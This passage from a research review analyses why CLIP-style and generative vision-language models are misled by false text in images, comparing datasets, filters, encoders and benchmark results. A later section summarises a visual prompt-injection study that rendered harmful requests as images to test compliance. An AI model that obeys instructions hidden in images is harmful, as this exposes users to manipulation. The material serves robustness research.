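Lin and colleagues did not test the models trained on their subsets with typographic attacks either. They evaluated the models on 38 standard tasks from DataComp and on the text-spotting tests. They showed that parrot captions can teach a model to read, but it is only an inference that these captions also make a model easier to fool. The inference is plausible because a model has to read a false label to follow it. However, Westerhoff and colleagues' results for larger language models show that reading well is not enough to make a model susceptible.

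Attacking just the models trained on the set with a CoTR of zero and on the random mix would be much more useful than attacking all the existing subset models. With 12 million pairs, ResNet-50 scored 34.9% and 36.0% on clean images after training on these sets, so a difference in object recognition could not explain a large difference under attack. Many of the subset models recognise too little for such a test, because a model with a clean accuracy of 1.2% can lose at most 1.2 points, however strongly it follows text.

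These two sets also lead to opposite predictions. The zero-CoTR set has text in every image, so if the share of images with text causes susceptibility, the model trained on it should be easier to fool. If repetition is the cause, the model trained on the random mix should be easier to fool. The same would be true if susceptibility comes from a lack of conflicting examples, because the zero-CoTR set has more images with text unrelated to the caption. Separating repetition from missing conflicts would take further comparisons:

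| Sets to compare | If text share matters | If repetition matters | If missing conflicts matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTR of zero and random mix | The zero-CoTR model is more susceptible | The random-mix model is more susceptible | The random-mix model is more susceptible |
| The same images with original captions and with the repeated words cut from the captions | No difference | Original captions make the model more susceptible | Original captions make the model more susceptible |
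| Parrot pairs plus text-free photographs, and the same pairs with wrong object names printed on those photographs | Wrong names make the model more susceptible | Little difference | Wrong names make the model less susceptible |

Cutting words from the captions doesn't change the images, so book covers and posters can't explain the result. But it also makes the captions shorter and less informative, so the experiment would need a control with an equal number of other words cut. In the last comparison, both sets contain the same parrot captions, and only the printed names differ. A control with meaningless strings on the photographs would show whether covering part of the object has an effect by itself.

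Each model would also need a reading test, to check whether susceptibility simply follows reading ability. Counting how often the model ranks the right word first would measure this ability better than the average similarity that Lin and colleagues used.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) uses two suitable measures for the attack itself, the usual accuracy on the depicted object and the text confusion rate, which is how often the model answers with the misleading word. Accuracy alone would make a model look susceptible if it made many mistakes but rarely chose the word, which could happen in a test with many categories. A model that ranks words well, has a low text confusion rate and still names the object correctly would have learned to read without following false labels.

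The training would take fairly little compute. Lin and colleagues trained their CLIP models on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors, and comparing the zero-CoTR set with the random mix requires only two such models, plus a few repeat runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

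## Comparing released models trained on different datasets

Nobody appears to have attacked the models that Lin and colleagues trained on their subsets, but many contrastive models trained on other datasets are publicly available. Westerhoff and colleagues attacked 99 of them with SCAM, their collection of photographs with misleading notes. Among ten models with the same type of vision encoder but different training data, accuracy under attack ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. Part of this range comes from how long the models trained, but models with the same amount of training still differ by about 20 points.

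### The photographs

Nine people took the photographs with nine smartphones, in places such as homes, shops and streets. The 1,162 photographs have 660 object labels and 206 misleading words, in 1,147 combinations, so a few odd words or objects can't have much effect on the result. The largest earlier collection, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs but only 100 objects and 100 words.

SCAM has three sets of images: one with handwritten notes, one with the notes blank, and one with the same words put back digitally in a plain font. For the two-way choice given to contrastive models, the team averages each option's text vector over 32 phrasings, such as "a blurry photo of the clock".

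Handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 points on average, and printed ones by 36. Among models with a clean accuracy above 90%, printed words also misled the model on about 95% of the photographs where handwritten ones had. Tests with printed words, such as ImageNet-Atr, therefore seem to measure largely the same weakness, but may overstate how much handwriting misleads models. Larger notes also lowered accuracy more than small ones.

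### One encoder, ten datasets

The ten models in this comparison all use ViT-B/16, the encoder that Cao and colleagues used for their main experiment. Seven of them trained on CommonPool, the unfiltered web collection behind DataComp, or on parts of it. Westerhoff and colleagues list only the accuracy under attack for these models. The table adds their clean accuracy and the amount of training:

| Training data | Different pairs | Pairs seen, counting repeats | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
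|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions with ImageNet category words | 317 million | 1.28 billion | 98.36% | 91.82% |
| CommonPool, images similar to ImageNet's | 293 million | 1.28 billion | 98.45% | 90.96% |
| CommonPool, basic rules | 298 million | 1.28 billion | 98.62% | 90.09% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion | 98.02% | 88.72% |
| DataComp, large | 140 million | 1.28 billion | 98.19% | 80.10% |
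| CommonPool, LAION's filter | 130 million | 1.28 billion | 97.59% | 79.24% |
| CommonPool, top 30% by CLIP score | 384 million | 1.28 billion | 98.54% | 71.15% |
| LAION-2B | about 2 billion | 34 billion | 98.71% | 69.16% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 13 billion | 98.67% | 69.04% |
| DataComp, extra large | 1.4 billion | 13 billion | 99.14% | 68.39% |

The first seven models are much closer to a controlled experiment than released models usually are. *DataComp* is a benchmark for comparing filters, so at each scale it fixes the encoder, the training settings and the number of pairs a model sees. A model with a smaller dataset sees each pair more times. The last three models saw 10 to 27 times as many pairs, so their place at the bottom of the table could be due to longer training as well as their data.

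With 1,162 photographs, the margin of error for each accuracy is two or three points. The last three models are therefore tied, and the order of the first three is unreliable.

### Filtering by CLIP score

The model trained on unfiltered data and the one trained on the top 30% by CLIP score had the same amount of training and almost the same clean accuracy, but the filtered model's accuracy under attack was 17.6 points lower. The result was similar on RTA-100, where the unfiltered model scored 87.2% and the filtered one 71.5%.

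Clean accuracy on SCAM is a poor measure of how well these models recognize objects, because nearly all of them score above 97% on the two-way choice. *DataComp* reports ImageNet accuracy of 45.9% for the unfiltered model and 57.8% for the filtered one. Unfiltered web data includes many useless pairs, such as a photograph of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg", so the filtered model probably learned more from the same number of pairs. It may also have learned to read better for the same reason, in which case filtering could make a model more susceptible to misleading text even without favoring captions that repeat the text in an image.

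The other filters help to test this explanation, because some of them improved object recognition about as much:

| Filter on CommonPool | ImageNet | Average over 38 tasks | Attacked accuracy on SCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 57.8% | 52.9% | 71.15% |
| Images similar to ImageNet's | 57.2% | 47.6% | 90.96% |
| Captions with ImageNet category words | 56.1% | 46.6% | 91.82% |
| LAION's filter | 55.3% | 50.1% | 79.24% |

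The first two models are almost equally good on ImageNet, yet differ by 20 points under attack. The image filter also relies on OpenAI's CLIP, using image vectors from the larger ViT-L/14 model to sort the pictures into 100,000 groups and keeping the groups closest to ImageNet's photographs. It doesn't compare images with their captions, which only have to be in English and not too short. The harm therefore seems to come from choosing pairs by how well image and caption match, not from using a CLIP model to choose data. Text that appears in both the image and the caption can raise the match score.

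ImageNet accuracy makes the image filter look better than it is, because the filter selects pictures like ImageNet's. Averaged over all 38 tasks in the benchmark, the model trained on image-filtered data scores five points lower than the one trained on pairs with high CLIP scores. Some of those tasks involve reading, such as recognising house numbers or judging the sentiment of a sentence shown as an image. So better object recognition is unlikely to explain the CLIP-score model's greater susceptibility to text, but better reading could.

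The DataComp dataset keeps only pairs that pass both the image filter and the CLIP-score filter, so all four combinations are available. This is the accuracy under attack for each:

| | All kinds of image | Only images similar to ImageNet's |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP-score filter | 88.72% | 90.96% |
| CLIP-score filter | 71.15% | 80.10% |

The CLIP-score filter lowers accuracy in both columns, but by less when the images resemble ImageNet's. One likely reason is that the image filter drops many book covers and posters, which have high CLIP scores mainly because of their text.

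DataComp's largest scale makes it possible to repeat the comparison with ViT-L/14 and ten times as much training:

| ViT-L/14 training data | ImageNet | SCAM, handwritten | SCAM, printed | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 72.3% | 74.68% | 68.56% | 65.80% |
| CommonPool, LAION's filter | 75.5% | 74.94% | 59.09% | 67.40% |
| CommonPool, top 30% by CLIP score | 76.4% | 57.62% | 48.84% | 51.80% |
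| DataComp, extra large | 79.2% | 60.38% | 52.97% | 56.00% |

Keeping the top 30% by CLIP score again lowered accuracy by about 17 points. LAION's filter didn't change accuracy with handwritten notes this time, although it had lowered ViT-B/16's by about nine points. This is surprising because LAION's filter also uses a CLIP score and keeps only about a tenth of the pool. If CLIP scores favor repeated text, a stricter filter should lower accuracy more.

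The two filters use different CLIP models for scoring, which could explain this. LAION's filter uses OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which scores 60.81% under attack, while the top-30% filter uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which scores only 40.14%. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that models trained on filtered data inherit the susceptibility of the scoring model, which would fit this result. But LAION's filter also removes captions that aren't in English. A CLIP model that works poorly in a language might still give a caption a high score if its words appear in the image, so a filter without a language rule could let through more captions that repeat text in the image. Separating these explanations would require training models on two selections that differ only in the scoring model.

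Without a count of the text in each of the seven training sets, these results also can't show whether text share, repetition or missing conflicts is responsible. CommonPool is public, so anyone with enough computing power could run a text detector over the sets and compare the counts with the scores under attack.

### Longer training

The large and extra-large DataComp sets were built with the same recipe, and the large pool is a random subset of the extra-large one, so captions should repeat visible text about equally often in both. But a ViT-B/16 trained on the large set had 80.10% accuracy under attack, compared with 68.39% for one trained on the extra-large set, which had slightly higher clean accuracy.

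The second model saw ten times as many pairs, in batches 11 times as large, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training. But other models show the same tendency. ViT-g/14, a much larger encoder, scored 69.25% under attack after seeing 12 billion pairs from LAION-2B, and 61.93% after seeing 34 billion in another run.

LAION-2B's low position among the ten datasets may partly reflect how long its model was trained. When *DataComp* compared equal-sized samples of LAION-2B and of CommonPool with LAION's filter applied, the resulting models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 55.7% and 55.3%. The two datasets are probably similar in other ways too. Under attack, the CommonPool model scored 79.24% after training on 1.28 billion pairs, and the LAION-2B model scored 69.16% after 34 billion, so much of that ten-point difference may be due to training 27 times as long.

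At the other extreme, 13 ViT-B/32 models processed only 13 million or 128 million pairs in training. Their accuracy changes by less than two points when the misleading word is added, and for most of them it goes up. The 13 include models whose data had passed a CLIP-score filter. The average drop across all 99 models is 26 points, but it would be about 30 without these 13.

These weak models choose the right object in roughly 73% to 91% of the clean photographs, but don't yet follow the text. This fits better with the idea that models start relying on text after they learn to recognise objects than with the idea that reading is an easy shortcut they learn early.

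The unfiltered ViT-B/16 model could be at an intermediate stage, in which it recognises objects well but can't yet read well enough for the notes to mislead it. Lin and colleagues' text-spotting scores provide a rough check. Judging by the ImageNet results, four of the models they tested are also in SCAM's list:

| Model | Text-spotting score | ImageNet | Clean accuracy on SCAM | Attacked accuracy on SCAM |
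|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium CommonPool, ViT-B/32 | 0.268 | 17.6% | 88.11% | 89.84% |
| Large CommonPool, ViT-B/16 | 0.338 | 45.9% | 98.02% | 88.72% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.317 | 63.3% | 96.47% | 60.81% |
| OpenCLIP on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 | 0.368 | 66.6% | 98.45% | 74.68% |

The model trained on the large unfiltered pool had a higher spotting score than OpenAI's CLIP, but it chose the misleading word in 11% of the photographs, compared with 39% for OpenAI's CLIP. OpenCLIP had the highest spotting score and was less susceptible than OpenAI's CLIP. Taken at face value, these figures are evidence against the hypothesis that susceptibility depends only on reading ability.

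These results are weak evidence, though, because spotting scores from separately trained models may not be comparable, and the printed words in that test are easier to read than handwriting on a small note. A better way to test whether each model can read the words it ignores would be to show it only the notes from SCAM, cropped from the photographs, and ask it to pick the right word from a list.

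### Web artifact attacks

Qraitem and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They compared models trained on LAION and on DataComp and found that the dataset had little effect on how often their attacks succeeded. The model trained on DataComp was slightly more robust.

Web artifact attacks use logos and bits of text that are common on the web. The text doesn't have to name the wrong category, as it does in an ordinary typographic attack. For example, "Retirement" can push a model toward classifying a person as a senior, and "J^P^N" can push it toward Japan. One of the lists of artifacts for "frowning" includes "FROG".

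To find such artifacts, the team used a CLIP model to pick out graphics from CC12M, sorted them by whether they contained text, and removed any text that exactly matched a category name. This left 87,000 artifacts. The team pasted each one at random positions on pictures from the wrong categories, using only ten pictures per category, and ranked the artifacts by how often the model switched to the target category. For the highest-ranked artifacts, they also looked for the most effective position, which was usually the top middle.

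The final test used new pictures and five tasks: identifying a person's gender, their age group, whether they were smiling, the type of an aircraft, and the country where a photograph was taken. An attack counted as a success only if the model chose the target category with the artifact in place and the correct category when a blank patch covered the same area. This rules out errors caused only by the artifact hiding something important. Text was the most effective kind of artifact, and success rates reached 90% in some settings. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Qraitem and colleagues report that text found this way worked better than earlier typographic attacks.

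The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The makers of LAION and DataComp both filtered their data by CLIP score, although Qraitem and colleagues call the LAION data "uncurated". Comparing the two datasets therefore shows little about the difference between filtered and unfiltered data. SCAM has the same result for this comparison, with the ViT-B/16 models trained on LAION-2B, LAION-400M and the extra-large DataComp set within one point of each other.

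That close agreement is partly luck, since the differences are larger with other encoders:

| Encoder | DataComp, extra large | LAION-2B | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.33% | 74.68% | 63.48% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.39% | 69.16% | 69.04% |
| ViT-L/14 | 60.38% | 62.53% | 66.75% |
| Average | 69.4% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

DataComp is well ahead with ViT-B/32 but behind with ViT-L/14. On average it has a small advantage, much as in the artifact attacks. The paper on those attacks is inconsistent about which LAION dataset it used. Its description of the models names LAION-2B but cites the LAION-400M paper, and its results name LAION-400M. Either dataset fits this explanation, because both were filtered by CLIP score.

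The type of attack could also have made the datasets look more alike. Searching for the most effective artifacts against each model can partly make up for differences in susceptibility. Guessing a country or someone's age from a photograph is also much harder than telling a clock from a taxi, so a weaker influence from the text may be enough to change the answer. Running the artifact attacks on the CommonPool models would show whether this matters. If the filter is the main cause, the unfiltered model should resist them much better than the one trained on the top 30% by CLIP score.

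### Encoders and training methods

DataComp's models were made for comparing datasets. Most of the other models in SCAM's list were made to be accurate, and their developers often changed the encoder, the data and the training method at the same time. Differences in susceptibility between these models can therefore have several causes, and some causes unrelated to the data have effects as large as that of a filter.

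One of these is the size of the square patches that a vision transformer (ViT) works with, such as 16 pixels for ViT-B/16. With LAION-2B as the training data, Westerhoff and colleagues found that models with smaller patches were generally more susceptible. The models in that comparison also differ in size, but ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are versions of the same encoder:

| Training data | ViT-B/32, attacked | ViT-B/16, attacked |
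|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 60.81% | 39.71% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.00% | 58.66% |
| DataComp, extra large | 79.33% | 68.39% |
| LAION-2B | 74.68% | 69.16% |
| LAION-400M | 63.48% | 69.04% |

MetaCLIP is Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's way of collecting data. In four of the five rows, the smaller patches make the model 5 to 21 points more susceptible. Smaller patches preserve more detail, which presumably makes small lettering easier to read. LAION-400M is the exception, and the published results don't explain why.

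Patch size may also explain why two studies disagree about model size. Qraitem and colleagues found that larger encoders were more vulnerable to text, while Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability. Qraitem and colleagues tested three encoders, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, which use progressively smaller patches.

Larger images don't always make a model easier to mislead, however. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 dropped from 40.14% to 33.85% when given larger images, but SigLIP's ViT-B/16 improved from 81.40% to 85.70% as image width rose from 224 to 512 pixels. A model that can read text more easily doesn't necessarily rely on it more.

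SigLIP models are less susceptible than most CLIP models in both studies. This could be due to SigLIP's different loss, or to WebLI, the private dataset on which Google trained its SigLIP models. To hold the data fixed, Westerhoff and colleagues compared two SigLIP-type and two CLIP-type models that shared a later multilingual training set. The SigLIP-type models averaged 75.80% and the CLIP-type models 69.04%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the larger pair. All four models also appear to reuse vision encoders from earlier SigLIP and CLIP models, which had already been trained on different data.

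Training data matters within the SigLIP family. A multilingual version of ViT-B/16 scored 89.66%, compared with 80.96% for the standard version at the same image size. One possible reason is that fewer of its training captions repeat English words, and all the notes in SCAM are in English.

The comparison between vision transformers and ResNets also depends heavily on which models are included. OpenAI's four transformers averaged 43.63% under attack and its five ResNets averaged 35.76%, but most of the transformers' advantage comes from ViT-B/32, which has the largest patches. Without it, their average drops to 37.90%.

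The training method can matter even when the data and the encoder stay the same. When trained on DataComp-1B, ViT-L/14 scored 60.38% with standard training and 72.61% with CLIPA, which saves compute by using smaller images for most of the training. Small text is harder to read in those images, which might explain the difference.

None of this fully explains why Westerhoff and colleagues found OpenAI's own models to be the most susceptible at every size. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the one trained on LAION-400M have the same type of encoder. Each learned from 400 million image-text pairs and saw about 13 billion pairs counting repeats. Yet OpenAI's model scored 40.14% under attack, while the LAION-400M model scored 66.75%. The cause must be either the content of the data or some less visible detail of the training.

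A CLIP-score filter can't explain the OpenAI model's result, because OpenAI collected its data before it had a CLIP model to score it with. The way OpenAI selected its data might be part of the explanation. MetaCLIP's ViT-L/14, which was trained on a similarly selected dataset of the same size, scored 57.71%, lower than the LAION-400M model. OpenAI's result would be well explained if its captions repeat visible text unusually often, but only OpenAI has the data needed to check.

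## Generative models trained to read

Apple's filter, which removes every image that contains text, suits a model that only has to name objects. A generative vision-language model also has to answer questions about invoices, charts and screenshots, so its developers add images full of text. The experiments with BLIP showed that a model trained without such images reads poorly. The question is therefore what teaches a generative model when to follow the text in an image and when to ignore it.

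Their training could help with this, because it uses images with questions and answers. The loss for one example is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(a_t \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives it, given the image, the question and the earlier tokens. The loss is low when the model gives every token of the correct answer a high probability.

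A contrastive model gets no question, so it has to fit a jar and its label into one vector, whatever the user wants to know. A generative model can learn to tell from the question which of the two matters, because reading lowers the loss when the question asks for the words on the label, and recognising the jar lowers it when the question asks what the object is. But when the label names the object correctly, reading it gives the right answer to both questions, so the model would have to learn the difference mainly from images in which the label and the object disagree.

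### How much of the training data is for reading

Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, describe an open collection of 24.3 million training samples from more than 200 public sources. They sort it into nine categories and give the size of each dataset. Adding up those sizes gives the following shares:

| Category | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing text in an image | 3.5 million | 14% |
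| Questions that require reading, mostly about documents | 2.4 million | 10% |
| Charts and tables | 2.2 million | 9% |
| Text only, without an image | 8.4 million | 35% |
| Everything else | 7.8 million | 32% |

The top three rows make up a third of all samples and about half of those with an image. Document samples also have some of the longest answers. One dataset of questions about documents supplies about 3 billion of the collection's 9.5 billion answer tokens.

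The categories are only a rough guide to how much reading the samples require. The category for questions that require reading includes about 71,000 samples from a test that asks general-knowledge questions about photographs, while about 459,000 samples based on screenshots are classed as "grounding", which means locating things in an image. A dataset's size also doesn't determine how often training draws on it. *Molmo2* (2026), which documents the data for another open model, lists one dataset with 470,000 examples that makes up 2.0% of training and another with 45,000 that makes up 1.5%.

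Other mixtures have quite different shares of text-reading data. *MWOP* (2026) describes a way to reduce the computation that generative models need to run. About 65,000 of the 282,293 samples for retraining the reduced models, or 23%, come from datasets tagged as text reading. For *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), a specialised document reader, the share is 70%, with 20% for general vision and 10% for text alone.

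None of FineVision's nine categories is for images whose text contradicts the object shown. Some of its 17 million images presumably contain misleading text, but nobody seems to have counted them. A model trained on it could therefore see millions of examples that teach it to read text and very few that teach it when to ignore text.

### How often a false label works

With the SCAM photographs, Westerhoff and colleagues also gave twelve generative models the choice between the object and the word on the note:

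| Model | Released | Clean accuracy | Attacked, handwritten | Attacked, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 98.09% | 39.50% | 44.04% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | January 2024 | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | January 2024 | 98.88% | 58.00% | 55.42% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | January 2024 | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | March 2025 | 97.24% | 58.05% | 64.80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 99.14% | 52.02% | 64.80% |
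| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 97.42% | 81.67% | 83.65% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | September 2024 | 98.88% | 71.01% | 74.65% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 99.23% | 88.12% | 87.18% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 99.40% | 84.68% | 87.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |

All twelve models recognise nearly every object when the note is blank, so poor object recognition can't explain why a handwritten word misleads some models more often than others. GPT-4o chose the handwritten word in about 3% of the photographs, while LLaVA-Llama 3 8B chose it in about 60%. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

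Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model makes the combination harder to mislead. Both families in the table only partly fit this conclusion. LLaVA 1.6 is no better at 13B than at 7B, and Gemma 3 is worse at 12B than at 4B with handwritten notes. The improvement comes entirely from the largest model in each family. LLaVA's largest model also uses a different language model, since the 13B version is built on Vicuna and the 34B version on Yi. Llama 3.2 Vision has 90 billion parameters but does worse than LLaVA 34B, so size alone doesn't determine the result.

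Results for the LLaVA models also suggest that susceptibility depends on more than reading ability. Westerhoff and colleagues list scores of 66.9% for the 13B model and 69.3% for the 34B model on TextVQA, the test with questions about text in photographs. The larger model reads slightly better, but the false label misled it in 15% of the photographs, compared with 42% for the smaller one.

Print misleads contrastive models more than handwriting does, but this isn't generally true of generative models, which average 72% accuracy with handwriting and 74% with print. Their mistakes are also less consistent between the two versions of a photograph. On average, the handwritten word misled a generative model in 325 photographs, and the same word in print misled it in only 201 of those (62%), compared with about 95% for the better contrastive models. Since the object and the word are the same in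 both versions, the generative models' choice must depend partly on details such as the lettering, or on chance in how they produce an answer.

Westerhoff and colleagues added the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but accuracy hardly changed. This may be because the warning doesn't say what to do with the text. Another possible reason is that in models like LLaVA the vision encoder processes the image without the question, so the warning can only affect the language model.

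*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a system whose vision encoder does receive the instruction. Misleading text reduced the baseline models' accuracy on ImageNet to 48.31%, and the new system did significantly better when told to ignore the text and name the object. The two tests differ in too many ways to show that the encoder's access to the instruction explains the different results, but they suggest that other instructions might work even though one warning failed.

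### What newer models read

The newest model in Westerhoff and colleagues' table came out in May 2025, and the developers of the models tested have released several generations since, so the table's scores can't be taken as the rate at which false labels mislead current models. More recent evidence is about how models read text in images rather than whether it misleads them.

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six models: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each of its 300 images contains two texts of equal length, one laid over the other. One text is drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In the example that gives the paper its title, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

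| Image size and text | People | Models, asked for all text | Models, told about both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels, outlined | 99.7% | 80.3–98.7% | 94.0–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels, shaded | 96.3% | 0% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels, outlined | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels, shaded | 98.7% | 93.7–100% | 95.0–100% |

The percentages count only texts that the reader transcribed without a mistake. The models could read the shaded letters very well once shrinking the image had erased the outlines, but not while the outlines were visible, even with step-by-step instructions to ignore them. When told that there were two texts, some models gave a second one, but it was usually unrelated to the real one. In some cases they had recognized a few of the shaded letters and guessed the rest.

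This resembles the experiments of Chen, Luo and Li, in which a large digit kept an encoder from learning about a small one. But here both signals are text, and the study included no objects to name, so it doesn't measure how easily false labels mislead the models. The results do make it unlikely that these models resist clearly printed false labels, such as "iPod" next to an apple, because they can't read them.

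The result also shows a weakness of testing reading separately, as with pictures of single words on a blank background. A model can read a text perfectly on its own but miss it completely when the image also contains something sharper. To find out whether a model read a false label and ignored it, or never read it, one would have to ask it to transcribe the label from the same photograph.

### Text that gives an instruction

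In visual prompt injection, the text in an image is an instruction to the model. The model errs by following an instruction it should have refused or ignored, rather than by misnaming something.

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of text and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL-4B to follow the instructions in each picture. Another run of GPT-4o judged whether the model had complied. The researchers varied the size of the text and blurred or rotated some of the pictures.

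Requests succeeded much less often when their text was barely readable, and heavy blurring also reduced success. Once the text was easy to read, making it larger changed little. Success rates varied much more between models than between legible text sizes. For GPT-4o and Claude, the same request worked considerably better as typed text than as an image, while for Mistral and Qwen the difference was smaller or almost absent.

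The team also compared each picture with its own text. Two separate models, which like CLIP turn images and text into vectors, measured how far the picture's vector was from that of the typed request. Across text sizes, the closer the two vectors were on average, the more often the request succeeded, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. (A correlation of −1 would mean that success rose in exact proportion as the distance fell.)

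That association is strong, but legibility alone could explain it. Readable text brings a picture's vector closer to that of its typed version and also lets a model understand the request. With one of the two models used to measure distance, more than half of the fall in distance came after success had largely levelled off, which would be odd if closeness itself made models comply.

The prompt told the models to follow the picture, so the study mainly measures whether they refuse harmful requests. Its images had no object for the text to contradict. Learning to disregard false labels when naming objects might therefore not improve a model's results here, and a model that refused every harmful request might still call a clock a taxi if it were labelled "taxi".

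Reading ability may also affect the two kinds of attack differently. The largest LLaVA model read best and was the hardest to mislead with false labels. But Westerhoff and colleagues note that Kimura and colleagues (2024), who studied visual prompt injection, found that models that read better were more susceptible. One possible explanation is that a model has to read all of a long instruction to obey it, whereas most models can easily read a single word on a note. Averaging over both kinds of attack could therefore hide opposite effects.

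### Is the vision encoder's data to blame?

If a generative model inherits its vision encoder's weakness to text in images, training captions that repeat visible text could explain why the model misnames objects. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the weakness is inherited, since the OpenAI encoder used in all their LLaVA models scored only 33.85% under attack when tested on its own.

This can't be the whole explanation, because attacked accuracy in the table ranges from 39.50% to 84.85% with that same encoder. The largest LLaVA must therefore receive enough information about the object to answer correctly in most photographs where the encoder alone would choose the word. This is possibly because the encoder's own answer depends on a single vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA receives a separate vector for each small patch. The clock and the note can then remain distinguishable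 until the language model combines them.

Gemma 3 supports the same conclusion. It uses a SigLIP encoder instead of OpenAI's. SigLIP encoders of that size scored between 84% and 89% under attack in the contrastive test, but Gemma 3 12B scored 52%. Google trained Gemma's encoder further, so it isn't identical to the ones in that test, but using a robust type of encoder didn't guarantee a robust model.

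To test the encoder's role more directly, Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 7B with a CLIPA encoder trained on DataComp-1B in place of OpenAI's. The two encoders have essentially the same architecture, but the CLIPA encoder scored 74.76% under attack when tested on its own. They kept the language model and closely followed LLaVA's original training procedure, which took about 18 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

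| Test | LLaVA with OpenAI's encoder | LLaVA with CLIPA encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SCAM, no misleading text | 97.16% | 89.66% |
| SCAM, handwritten | 54.69% | 45.48% |
| SCAM, printed | 51.55% | 46.08% |
| RTA-100 | 48.30% | 47.30% |
| TextVQA | 46.93% | 45.57% |
| MMBench, general questions about images | 64.32% | 60.22% |

On its own, the CLIPA encoder was 41 points more accurate under attack than OpenAI's, but this advantage disappeared inside LLaVA. LLaVA with the CLIPA encoder lost 44 points when the handwritten word was present, compared with 42 for the original. It was also less accurate on clean photographs, which suggests that the language model didn't work as well with the new encoder.

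The almost equal TextVQA scores help to explain the result, because the CLIPA encoder seems to pass on about as much readable text as OpenAI's does. When used alone, it was probably robust because it gave that text less weight in the final vector, rather than because it failed to read it. LLaVA's language model doesn't have to keep that weighting. Both versions were trained on the same questions and answers, and may have learned from them to treat the text in much the same way.

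The experiment covers only two encoders and one small language model, and the team didn't adjust the training settings for the new encoder, which might have preserved more of its robustness. Westerhoff and colleagues also cite Malik and colleagues (2025), who gave LLaVA an encoder trained to resist manipulated images and found that this made it more robust to several attacks, including misleading text. So the encoder can affect robustness, but the effect of its pretraining data doesn't necessarily carry over to the finished model. For LLaVA-type models, the data used in later training is at least as plausible a cause of vulnerability to misleading text as the captions the encoder learned from.

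### The balance of text and images in training

The language model has usually learned from a huge amount of text before it receives any images, and later training includes text-only data as well as images. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Words or Vision* that this imbalance makes models trust text too much. They tested how models respond when text and image disagree, and how further training changes those responses. They put the misleading text in the prompt rather than in the image, so they didn't study typographic attacks.

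For each question about an image, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and another that supported a wrong one. Passages from Wikipedia served as irrelevant text. The team gave these texts to ten models, along with the image and a warning that the text might contain errors. They measured text preference as

$$\text{text preference} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}}$$

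where $p_{\text{text}}$ is how often the model gives the answer it would give from the text alone, and $p_{\text{image}}$ is how often it gives the one it would give from the image alone. They counted only cases in which those two answers differ. On VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, wrong descriptions had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy without description | Accuracy with wrong description | Text preference |
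|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 79.45% | 28.69% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 81.02% | 37.61% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 82.96% | 42.87% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.51% | 50.79% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39% | 70.75% | 27.1% |

Again, the largest LLaVA is the hardest of the three to mislead, but the wrong description still halves its accuracy, even though most of the handwritten notes didn't mislead it. A large language model can therefore be misled by one kind of text and not by another. The comparison doesn't show that typed text is inherently more misleading, because a sentence written to answer the question is much stronger evidence than one word on a piece of paper.

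Deng and colleagues support their explanation with a mathematical bound on the model's expected error. Suppose that training includes *N* text-only examples and *M* examples with images. In simplified form, the bounds contain these terms:

$$\text{text tasks: } \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} \qquad \text{image tasks: } \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is the error from learning one kind of task with data from the other. With 99 text-only examples for every example with an image, the multiplier is 0.01 for text tasks and 0.99 for image tasks. The model could then be much more reliable with text than with images, and might come to favor text.

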